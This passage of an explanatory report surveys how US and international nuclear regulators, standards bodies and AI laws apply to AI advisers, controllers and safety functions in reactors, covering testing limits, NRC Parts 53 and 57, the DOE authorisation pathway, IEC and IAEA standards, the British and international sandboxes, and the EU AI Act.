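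If it doesn't, the applicant usually has to provide a different way to do the job, such as a simple analogue circuit or an action that operators have time to take. Under a 2023 Commission policy, the applicant can also make a case based on risk. Reviewers also consider software that acts when it shouldn't, which is the more likely concern with a controller.

An applicant can leave a fault out of the analysis by showing that the device is simple enough to test completely. A memoryless device that compares one 12-bit reading with a fixed limit has 4,096 possible inputs, so engineers can try them all. A neural network that takes eight such readings has 2^96 possible inputs, which would take about 2.5 trillion years to test at a billion per second. Mathematical proof can cover some small networks, but the applicant would have to persuade the NRC to accept it in place of complete testing.

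### What the gap assessment found

In 2023 the NRC commissioned the non-profit Southwest Research Institute to find where NRC rules might not fit AI. For its report, published in October 2024, the institute examined the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it asked whether AI could be used within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow AI, and whether the guide explained adequately how to evaluate AI. The institute found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories.

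| Category | The potential gap |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | The guide assumes that a person does the task |
| Special computations | It gives too little help in judging an AI calculation |
| Tests before operation | Its list of tests may omit AI systems |
| Habitability | It protects a control room for people who may no longer be there |
| Periodic tests and monitoring | It assumes that people carry out the checks |
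| Safety software | It is adequate for AI but may need a supplement |
| Radiation safety support | It reserves tasks for certified professionals |
| Training and human factors | It does not cover how operators' jobs would change |

More guides dealt with periodic testing than with any other topic. AI could conflict mainly with rules that explicitly or implicitly assume a person will act. However, most NRC requirements specify what must happen but not who must do it. This could allow an AI to do the work, but it could also let an AI satisfy the wording without anyone checking whether it does the job as well as a person. For example, a technician reading a gauge may also smell burning insulation, though no rule about reading that gauge tells them to report it.

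Existing guides on control room habitability call for clean air, enough oxygen and low radiation, which generally protect the equipment too. The institute suggests that guidance for autonomous plants could concentrate on the equipment, which would be reasonable if nobody ever had to return to the control room. If the safety case relies on a crew taking over after an AI failure, the crew must be able to reach the room during the accident, and it must be fit for people even if it is normally empty.

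The gap in testing before operation is simpler to close. Existing plants already test modifications before relying on them. For an AI, the institute calls for tests of software malfunctions, fail-safe behaviour and cybersecurity, with cybersecurity tests needed even when the AI has no safety role. It also wants fail-safe designs that recognise inputs very different from the training data, identify anomalous outputs and stop errors from spreading.

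Existing rules restrict AI in a few calculations. Regulations on emergency core cooling and metal toughness require physics-based models, which a purely statistical model could not replace. The institute judged the guidance insufficient for evaluating AI in calculations more generally.

### The staff's preferred solution

The institute recommended guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and the testing of computations and predictions. It also advised the NRC to study other agencies' work and run a pilot. A staff working group considered these recommendations, and Dennis presented its conclusions in September 2025.

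The group discussed nine options and preferred five: a technical report, a research letter, interim guidance for reviewers, a desk guide for staff, and a single regulatory guide for all AI. It ranked four lower: revising existing guides one by one, relying on AI standards from professional bodies, changing nothing, and writing a new regulation. The standards ranked low partly because existing ones don't readily fill the gaps the institute found.

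None of the preferred documents would bind a plant owner as a regulation does, but they are faster to issue and can vary by subject. An inspector could use a desk guide, for example, while a company preparing a cybersecurity plan would need a different document. The group proposed starting with uses that plants are close to adopting, such as online monitoring. This is sensible for the adviser in the feedwater example, but it delays guidance on the controller.

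Progress since then has been modest. The NRC published a new AI strategic plan within a week of the presentation. The pilot was the mock review by Argonne and Sandia, and the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists a discussion of the draft report in March 2026. The next public workshop, in September 2026, covered the NRC's own use of AI and its progress on regulating AI at plants.

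### New reactors under Part 53

Developers of new reactors can also apply under Part 53, an optional licensing framework for any type of reactor. It took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. The NRC (2026) describes it as the first new set of rules for initial reactor licensing since 1989. The older Parts 50 and 52 remain available.

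An applicant under Part 53 uses a systematic risk assessment to show that the plant meets its safety criteria, and classifies equipment by its contribution to safety. An AI controller could therefore be treated differently at two plants, depending on what its mistakes could cause. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* explains that section 53.1550 replaces section 50.59 for later changes. An owner must consider whether a change affects the important accident sequences, overall risk, equipment classification or defence in depth.

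The rule affects autonomy most through staffing. Part 53 creates a category of self-reliant-mitigation facilities, whose designs meet the safety criteria without relying on human action to limit an accident. These facilities can use "generally licensed reactor operators" instead of operators whom the NRC licenses individually. According to Perkins Coie, this gives developers flexibility in the number, type and location of staff. Section 53.730 also lets applicants base the number of licensed operators on analysis of their own plant, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

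A plant can qualify without any AI, because the category depends on how the design responds to accidents, not on how it runs normally. Adding an AI controller could put the plant's status in doubt. If a wrong command could close the air duct that cools the reactor, and the safety analysis relied on a person to reopen it, the plant would no longer meet the definition.

The flexibility over location makes remote operation easier to propose, but the developer must still show that the communication link is safe and secure. Part 53 bases its cybersecurity requirements on the harm an attack could cause, so a very safe design may face lighter requirements, provided the analysis of harm includes deliberate misuse of the controller.

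Part 53 also allows load following, which it defines as automatic changes in output in response to outside signals. K&L Gates reports that section 50.54 does not currently allow this at older plants. The developer has to ensure that demand for electricity can't lead to unsafe operation. If a grid signal calls for a rise from 80% to 100% power when uneven xenon in the core makes 90% the highest safe level, a fixed limit outside the AI should cap power at 90%, however much the AI was rewarded in training for following demand.

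Neither law firm lists an AI provision among the rule's main features. Part 53 allows for plants with few operators and for automatic power changes, but a developer who wants AI to run such a plant still has to propose the evidence. Perkins Coie notes that some companion guidance is still being prepared and that the first applicants will have no precedents to follow.

### The Part 57 proposal

The NRC has also proposed Part 57, a separate framework for microreactors. The proposal would amend 21 other parts, including those on security, fitness for duty and radiation protection. It would not amend Part 55, which governs individual operator licences, so any special licensing rules for microreactor operators would have to appear elsewhere, most likely in Part 57.

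Part 57 is a proposed framework for a class of reactor, not a rule about AI, and its staffing terms could change before the NRC adopts it. For now, a developer licensing a microreactor should plan around Part 50, 52 or 53.

### The Energy Department's route

The Department of Energy can authorise some reactors itself, including privately built test reactors under contract with it. An executive order of May 2025 directed the department to approve at least three reactors outside the national laboratories, with the goal of starting a chain reaction in each by 4 July 2026. The department's *Authorization Pathway for Nuclear Facilities* (DOE-STD-1271-2025) sets out the process. The developer first agrees with the department on the applicable requirements, then submits a preliminary and a final safety analysis. The department aims to approve each document or return significant comments within 45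 days. A team then checks that the plant and staff are ready, and a joint group oversees the start-up tests.

The standard names AI and machine learning as technologies for autonomous operation and lists requirements for small reactors that use autonomous operation. Several of these address problems that the NRC's guides do not resolve.

| Requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Increase the AI's authority in steps and test each one | The number of tests and the acceptable failure rate |
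| Keep the AI physically separate from the protection system | The two may still share a detector if the AI cannot affect its signal |
| Give the AI no way to defeat cooling, shutdown, shielding or the barrier around the fuel | How to show this for every combination of commands |
| Provide a watchdog timer, which detects a late or missing signal | A program can run on time and still give wrong commands |
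| Produce the same output from the same inputs | The output can be wrong every time |
| Document the decision logic so that operators can understand it | How to test their understanding |

The shared detector is the weakest of these points, because its drift would mislead both systems.

The list also includes manual shutdown. Operators must be able to trip the reactor at any time by a route that the AI doesn't control, for example with a button outside the reactor room. They also need manual controls that can bring the reactor to cold shutdown, and operators' commands must override the AI's decisions. The operator on watch has to be close enough to hardwired controls to respond in time. The standard allows remote operation over a secure link, but this proximity requirement would make it difficult to have the only operator hundreds of miles away.

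The provisions on learning are less clear. The standard recommends that the AI's memory not affect its output. Read literally, this would count against an ordinary control loop, whose integral term is a memory of past errors. The standard makes an exception for parameters that machine learning adjusts, but it requires the developer to log them. It appears to allow some learning during operation, even though each adjustment could make earlier tests outdated.

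It's also unclear how binding the list is. The items are called requirements in the heading, but they appear in an attachment of "additional guidance" for the department's reviewers. Contractors may propose alternatives to the department's requirements, so two developers could agree to different conditions. Outsiders would need to see both agreements to know what each developer had to prove.

### Taking test results to the NRC

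In late 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences reuse analyses and test data from reactor demonstrations run by the Department of Energy or the military. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that the rule takes effect 30 days after publication in the Federal Register. Applicants must still show that the commercial plant meets the NRC's requirements and identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Voluntary guidance on using this route took effect on 23 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

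Neither account of the rule mentions AI, but in practice the rule gives developers a way to bring the results of an AI trial to the NRC. Measurements of the reactor's response to heat, or of how fast a control drum turns, would be the most valuable results. The AI's own record would count for less, because running the demonstration for 2,000 hours without a failure would exclude only failure rates above about one per month of operation, at 95% confidence, and only for the version that ran.

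The applicant would also have to explain any requirement that the Energy Department waived. Demonstrating an AI with an experienced engineer beside the reactor does not show that it can run a plant from a distant control room.

### Is oversight loosening too soon?

Critics object that the United States is relaxing nuclear regulation before it has rules for AI. Fierce Network's *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, an opinion piece by Steve Saunders, contends that the industry has deployed AI at four reactors despite the absence of AI-specific rules. These four very different cases include Diablo Canyon, where AI searches documents, and what appears to be Purdue's tiny research reactor. AI without its own regulation is still subject to 50.59, the technical specifications and the cybersecurity rules, but Saunders is right that none of them states what evidence would be enough for a learned controller.

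A more substantial criticism is about the regulator's independence. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), by Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, argues that AI companies' claims that they urgently need electricity have put unprecedented pressure on nuclear regulators. Guerra and Khlaaf object that governments are reconsidering established principles, such as keeping radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, without well-tested replacements. They also criticise using an AI arms race to justify making regulators less independent. Their argument is mainly about building reactors to power AI, but it is relevant to using AI to control reactors because the same regulator would judge both.

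The Energy Department's route has drawn similar objections. Camacho (2025), in *Nuclear regulator signs on to streamlined reactor licensing*, reported on an agreement to focus the NRC's reviews of reactors already approved by the department on new risks and safety issues. Some scientists and former regulators warned that this could endanger the public. The campaign groups Beyond Nuclear and NIRS (2026) argued in comments on the proposed data rule that the NRC's plan to speed up decisions conflicted with the Atomic Energy Act and other laws.

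The NRC denies that it is giving up its role. In the final rule, quoted in FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, it states that nothing allows it "to forego an independent review" and that the underlying requirements stay the same. It also added a subsection confirming that the rule does not change safety standards. The NRC maintains that its framework is generally sufficient for AI, though more guidance would help in some areas. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Dennis likewise called the regulations "fairly flexible enough" for AI.

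The NRC is probably right that its rules can accommodate AI, because most of them specify results instead of methods, but applicants may still not know what to submit, or reviewers what to accept. The staff working group ranked "maintain the status quo" among the less desirable options, and according to Dennis's slides, without guidance both sides find it difficult to tell whether an application is complete. This problem is manageable for document tools and most advisory tools, but the first application for an AI that moves rods or valves would in effect set the standard.

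Flexible rules also depend heavily on the people who apply them. FedScoop reports that the NRC has unusually high staff losses, and that the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people. The NRC has also narrowed the role of its panel of independent experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The 2025 executive order behind these reforms limits the committee to "novel or noteworthy" issues, but those would include the first application to let a learned model control a power reactor.

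## What do international standards and other regulators require?

Regulators outside the United States are in much the same position as the NRC. They have long-standing requirements for nuclear software that were written without trained models in mind, and a growing set of AI documents that are mostly guidance. The laws most likely to apply to AI in a plant's controls are the general AI laws of the European Union and South Korea.

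### Software standards that follow the safety class

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes standards for electrical equipment and arranges its nuclear standards in four levels (IEC, *Nuclear facilities*, 2023). IEC 61513, at the top, sets general requirements for whole instrument and control systems. It is the nuclear interpretation of IEC 61508, the general standard whose conditions on the zero-failure rule were mentioned earlier. The second level covers subjects such as classification, software, cybersecurity and control rooms, and the third covers particular equipment and methods. The fourth consists of technical reports, which set no requirements.

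An owner starts with IEC 61226, which defines the categories A, B and C described earlier, because the category determines which software standard applies. IEC 60880 covers software for category A functions, such as tripping the reactor, and IEC 62138 covers categories B and C. A function outside the three categories needs neither. These standards are voluntary until a regulator, licence or contract requires them. The NRC relies mainly on American standards such as IEEE 603.

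The IEC categories can include equipment that US rules do not treat as safety-related. If a plant's safety analysis assumes that a feedwater controller keeps the steam generators' water level within limits, the controller could fall into category B or C, and IEC 62138 would apply.

The requirements are strictest for category A, where developers write simple programs whose timing and memory use they can establish in advance, and an independent team checks each stage of the work against the previous one. IEC 62138 allows more use of existing products and requires less detailed evidence, especially for category C.

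### Four demands on a trained network

The table applies four usual requirements for nuclear software to a neural network. The standards don't address how to do this, so the table is an engineering interpretation.

| Demand | What a network can meet as written | What it can meet in another form | What it cannot meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete requirements | Inputs, ranges, timing and forbidden outputs | A required result at the plant, such as power within 1 point of the target | A full description of what to recognise, such as every pattern that indicates a leak |
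| Traceability to code | Links to the program that runs the network | Links from each requirement to training data, reward and tests | Links from a requirement to particular parameters |
| Predictable behaviour | The same output from the same input, if the network is frozen | Proved limits on the output over a stated range | A response that an engineer can foresee by reading the parameters |
| Test coverage | Every line of the program | A sample from every part of the operating envelope | Every combination of inputs |

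A small frozen network does best on timing. Suppose a controller has eight readings, two layers of 64 neurons and one output. Every decision takes

8 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 1 = 4,672 multiplications

whatever the readings are, so engineers can set a limit on its computing time more easily than for a program with many branches. A language-model agent does worse, because the length of its answer varies and the software often picks words partly at random.

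Coverage is the most misleading of the four. A single test runs nearly every line of a network's program, so full line coverage shows almost nothing. Coverage of the operating envelope is more informative, but the number of tests it requires grows quickly. If engineers divide each of the eight readings into ten bands, there are 100 million combinations. A computer that checks 1,000 outputs a second can check one for each combination in about 28 hours. Simulating the plant for ten minutes after each output, at 100 times real speed, would take 19 years. Even then, testing one point in each combination doesn't show how the network behaves at other points in the same bands.

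Code must also be traceable back to requirements. Reviewers of category A software look for code that isn't, because it might do something nobody wanted. They can't check the network's 4,672 parameters this way. A network therefore cannot satisfy IEC 60880 as engineers normally apply it, and a developer would have to persuade the regulator to accept a departure. For category C, the substitutes in the third column might be enough.

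### Documents written for AI

IEC TR 63468, published in 2023, was the first report on AI from the IEC's nuclear committee. It lists "intelligent control" among the possible uses but concentrates on applications with no safety role, because regulators had not yet settled their approach. It uses a strict definition of autonomy from a general AI standard, under which an autonomous system can change its own operating domain or goal without outside intervention. By that definition, the one-rod controller and Purdue's four-step design are only automated.

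The report proposed a series of nuclear AI standards and a working group to write them. That group now exists, according to *Artificial intelligence for nuclear facilities*, a page from the German electrical standards body DKE. One proposed document would set requirements for explaining an AI's output. But *New Work Item Proposal*, published by the British standards body BSI, shows that this document would exclude instruments and controls important to safety, so it would not help with the hardest cases.

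Outside the nuclear field, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), distinguishes three situations. AI may work inside a safety function, a separate conventional safety function may guard equipment that AI controls, or developers may use AI to design a safety function. According to BSI, the report's successor, TS 22440, keeps the same scope and will have three parts, for requirements, guidance and examples.

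The IAEA's safety standard for nuclear plant design, SSR-2/1, applies to any computer in a safety system. Experts independent of the designer and supplier must assess the equipment. If the necessary reliability can't be demonstrated with high confidence, the plant needs a different means of performing an essential safety function. This second requirement would probably apply to a neural network in a protection system. SSR-2/1 generally binds a plant only through national law, but many countries base their rules on it.

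The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* has less authority than the safety standards, which it treats as fixed limits. Experts from several countries wrote it to help plants design, develop and deploy AI.

| Document | Status in 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| IEC TR 63468 | Published May 2023, current | Advice |
| IEC specification on explaining AI | Proposed | Would set requirements, except for systems important to safety |
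| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published January 2024, current | Advice |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development | Part 1 would set requirements |
| IAEA report on deploying AI | Published September 2025 | Expert opinion, without the consensus of member states |

The entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* shows that the third part of TS 22440 was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026. DIN's *Nuclear facilities* (2025) lists the German edition of IEC TR 63468 as a valid standard, but the IEC's text sets no requirements.

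### What three regulators agreed on

In September 2024 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), ONR and the NRC jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which they describe as neither requirements nor guidance. The paper sorts uses of AI by the consequence of a failure and by how much the AI decides.

| If the AI fails | A person decides with the AI's help | The AI decides, supervised or alone |
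|---|---|---|
| Little or no effect on safety or security | Region 1 | Region 2 |
| Possibly a significant effect | Region 3, such as a tool that helps maintain safety systems | Region 4, such as AI that optimises control or protection |

Regions 3 and 4 differ mainly in the time available. In region 3, someone can verify the AI's output before acting on it, while in region 4 verification may be technically possible but too slow. If a mistake by the feedwater adviser could significantly affect safety, the adviser belongs in region 3 when operators have a minute to respond, but effectively in region 4 when they have ten seconds. This distinction is an improvement on most scales of autonomy, which would give both cases the same level.

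A tool in a low region can still cause harm. The regulators give the example of an AI that analyses turbine maintenance data and recommends doing less maintenance. The turbine might then trip more often, which would trip the reactor and put more demands on its protection system, even though the AI wasn't connected to any controls. An owner therefore has to work out how the AI's advice could affect the plant before choosing a region. The paper doesn't quantify the risk.

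The regulators prefer the simplest technology that can do the job, and warn that AI may needlessly complicate a straightforward system. If an owner does use AI, the regulators see advantages in dividing it into small modules, each with a defined task. Staff can then trace a fault to one module and repair it without disturbing the others, which is much harder with a single large model. However, a module may perform differently in a new place, such as when a camera system trained to spot fires in an auxiliary building is used in a room full of safety equipment. Modules can also pass errors to one another. In Purdue's design, for example, a wrong diagnosis leads the system to select the wrong rules.

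The joint paper calls for continuous monitoring of the AI and its physical surroundings, including accuracy, error rates and signs of an attack. Accuracy is hard to monitor in service because someone has to know the right answer. If an AI adviser attributes a fault to a valve, technicians may not open that valve until the next refuelling, so wrong diagnoses could go unrecorded for months. Checking whether the inputs still resemble the training data gives an earlier warning but doesn't show whether the diagnoses are right.

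On human factors, the regulators point out that operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and notice when it misbehaves. They can't do this with a black box. Developers should therefore work out:

- what operators need to know about the AI, and how they will monitor it
- how the AI monitors itself
- how the operators or the AI will recognise that a person has to intervene
- how control passes between them, and when operators may give it back

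Training should cover AI failures and how to restore the AI afterwards. The regulators also suggest keeping minimum qualifications for jobs that AI assists, so that people can still do the work without it.

CNSC, ONR and NRC write in the paper that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance of safety for most AI. They therefore expect most of the assurance to come from the equipment around the AI. They also warn that acceptance by one regulator does not commit the others.

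### Two separate judgements in Britain

ONR sets goals and expects the plant's owner to show how the plant meets them. For computers in safety systems, its inspectors judge two things separately. "Production excellence" means that the supplier followed good standards, managed quality well and tested thoroughly. "Independent confidence-building measures" are checks of the finished product by people independent of the supplier. Kuball's two legs of evidence follow this division, and researchers working for ONR describe it as current practice that a framework for AI must fit.

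The division suits a trained model better than a single judgement would. An independent team can draw its own test cases, search for failures and attempt proofs on the frozen network without knowing how the developers trained it. The first judgement is harder to satisfy, because good records of the data and training show that the developers worked carefully but don't explain the network's decisions. ONR's principles call for compensating measures aimed at the particular weakness in production, so many extra tests would not automatically make up for missing traceability. The principles may change, because ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) is a new edition for consultation.

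ONR has explored AI through regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators and companies work through a realistic case before anyone applies for permission. The recommendations in ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) include introducing AI in phases and assuming that existing training data are no longer adequate when a system moves to a new operation. The trade magazine Operations Engineer describes a stricter rule from the same pilot, to assume that the AI fails every time if the consequences are significant.

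The sodium cold trap from the mock US review shows what this rule would do. The trap blocks once in ten years and the routine inspection misses one blockage in ten. Without any credit for the AI, the plant would have

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 undetected blockages a year

This is ten times the acceptable rate in that example, so the owner would need a second conventional check. The AI could still help find blockages early, but the safety case would not depend on it.

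A second, seven-month project brought together more than 20 people from ten organisations, including the companies responsible for Hinkley Point C and for Sellafield, a large site with old nuclear facilities to clean up (ONR, 2026). The project examined two uses of AI to classify images or video, and ONR found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with existing regulation. This is weak evidence about reactor control, since neither system controls anything and ONR does not treat the findings as a formal position. The project also aimed to prepare for a gradual move to AI with more autonomy and greater safety significance. For such systems, ONR suggests that owners may need extra protection during commissioning and early operation, until they understand the risks better.

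### The international sandbox

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) runs a larger regulatory sandbox called RegLab. *International Regulatory Sandbox* (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025) describes it as a joint project from March 2025 to September 2027 that grew out of the British pilot and a 2024 international trial. Sefta and Smeatham stress that a sandbox is not a short cut through regulation and doesn't mean that regulators endorse a product.

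The first cycle was the exercise described earlier on AI that looks for anomalies in live plant data. According to NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, AI systems must provide justifications for their output that others can quantify and audit. Participants wanted data that represent the plant, because quantity can't make up for unrepresentative data. They also discussed using AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits. Nuclear News reports that they insisted on diverse and redundant barriers for this use. An AI system used this way would not operate any controls, but an error in its estimate could use up margin that the protection system was designed to have.

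The second cycle dealt more directly with autonomy. NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting in Jeju, South Korea, where about 40 people from eight countries considered AI agents that plan maintenance, both under human supervision and fully autonomously. The agents would not move control rods, but a poor maintenance plan can still affect a reactor, as the joint paper's turbine example shows. A public report is due. The third cycle, planned for later in 2026, is on remote operation.

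### China, South Korea and France

The published material on China comes mostly from industry. An annex to the IAEA report covers a framework for intelligent nuclear plants from the China Nuclear Power Engineering Company, a plant designer. China's binding design rule, HAF 102, closely follows the IAEA's SSR-2/1, so an AI in a safety system would face similar demands for reliability and diversity. The plans for ADANES don't show how the Chinese regulator would apply those demands to a model that keeps learning.

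South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lists the safe management and operation of nuclear facilities among the areas where AI can count as "high-impact". Companies responsible for such AI must manage its risks, explain its results as far as possible, arrange human oversight and keep records. These duties apply to companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, so it is less clear what a plant owner must do when it only uses a controller bought from another company. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute takes part in RegLab and hosted the Jeju workshop, but it is a research body and does not license reactors.

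In France, a ministerial order of 7 February 2012 requires owners to identify the equipment important for protecting people and the environment and to qualify it in proportion to what is at stake. An AI controller would have to meet the same requirement as any other equipment in that group. The French regulator, ASNR, takes part in RegLab and works with the NRC and the German safety organisation GRS on AI that analyses text such as event reports. That project is about tools for regulators and does not establish what ASNR would accept in a control room.

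### Does the EU AI Act reach reactor control?

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" AI. For the uses relevant here, these duties are due to apply from December 2027. This category includes AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including the supply of electricity. The duties can therefore apply to AI used in electricity plant control, but only if it is a safety component. The Act as adopted in 2024 defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. An AI that shuts down a turbine before it spins too fast meets this definition, while a document search tool normally does not.

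It is less clear whether a controller for normal operation counts as a safety component. The Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as ones that protect it but are not necessary for it to function. A controller that the reactor needs to run does not fit that description. But its failure might endanger people, which would satisfy the definition in the Act's articles, and the articles carry more legal weight than the preamble.

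It is also unclear whether the Act covers AI in the strictly nuclear parts of a plant. The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from a 2022 directive, whose preamble indicates that those parts belong under nuclear law. An owner might therefore argue that the Act covers an AI that controls the turbine but not one that moves the control rods. The Act has no exemption for nuclear plants, so relying on this argument without confirmation from the authorities would be unwise.

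If the Act does apply, the supplier must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical records and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For this group of uses, the supplier generally checks its own compliance, which is much weaker scrutiny than a nuclear regulator's review. The Act's strictest consequence may be for full autonomy, because people must be able to oversee and interrupt a high-risk system, a duty that would be hard to reconcile with a reactor AI that nobody could stop.

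### The rules side by side

The table compares an adviser that diagnoses faults, a controller that is not classed as safety-related in the US, and an AI inside the protection system. An owner may have to meet the requirements in several rows, and complying with a general AI law does not replace a nuclear safety case.

| Standard or rule | Adviser | Non-safety controller | Safety function |
|---|---|---|---|
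| IEC standards: voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires them | Control room standards, and software standards if the function has a category | IEC 62138 if in category B or C | IEC 61513, and IEC 60880 for category A |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469: advice | Little direct bearing | A conventional safety function guards the equipment | AI inside a safety function |
| IAEA SSR-2/1: generally binding through national law | Applies if the equipment is important to safety | The same | Independent assessment, and a diverse means if reliability is not shown |
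| Joint principles paper: neither requirements nor guidance | Region 1 or 3 | Region 2, or 4 if a failure could significantly affect safety | Region 4 |
| United States: binding | 10 CFR 50.59 if it changes procedures or analysed actions | 50.59, and the limits on who may operate the controls | General Design Criteria and IEEE 603, usually with a licence amendment |
| United Kingdom: binding goals | Safety case in proportion to the risk | The same | The same, with production excellence and independent confidence-building |
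| France, 2012 order: binding | Qualification if important for protection | The same | Qualification in proportion to what is at stake |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act: binding | High-impact if it could seriously affect life or safety | The same | Probably high-impact |
| EU AI Act: high-risk duties due from December 2027 | Covered if its failure endangers people or property | The same, but unsettled for nuclear parts | Probably covered, with the same doubt |
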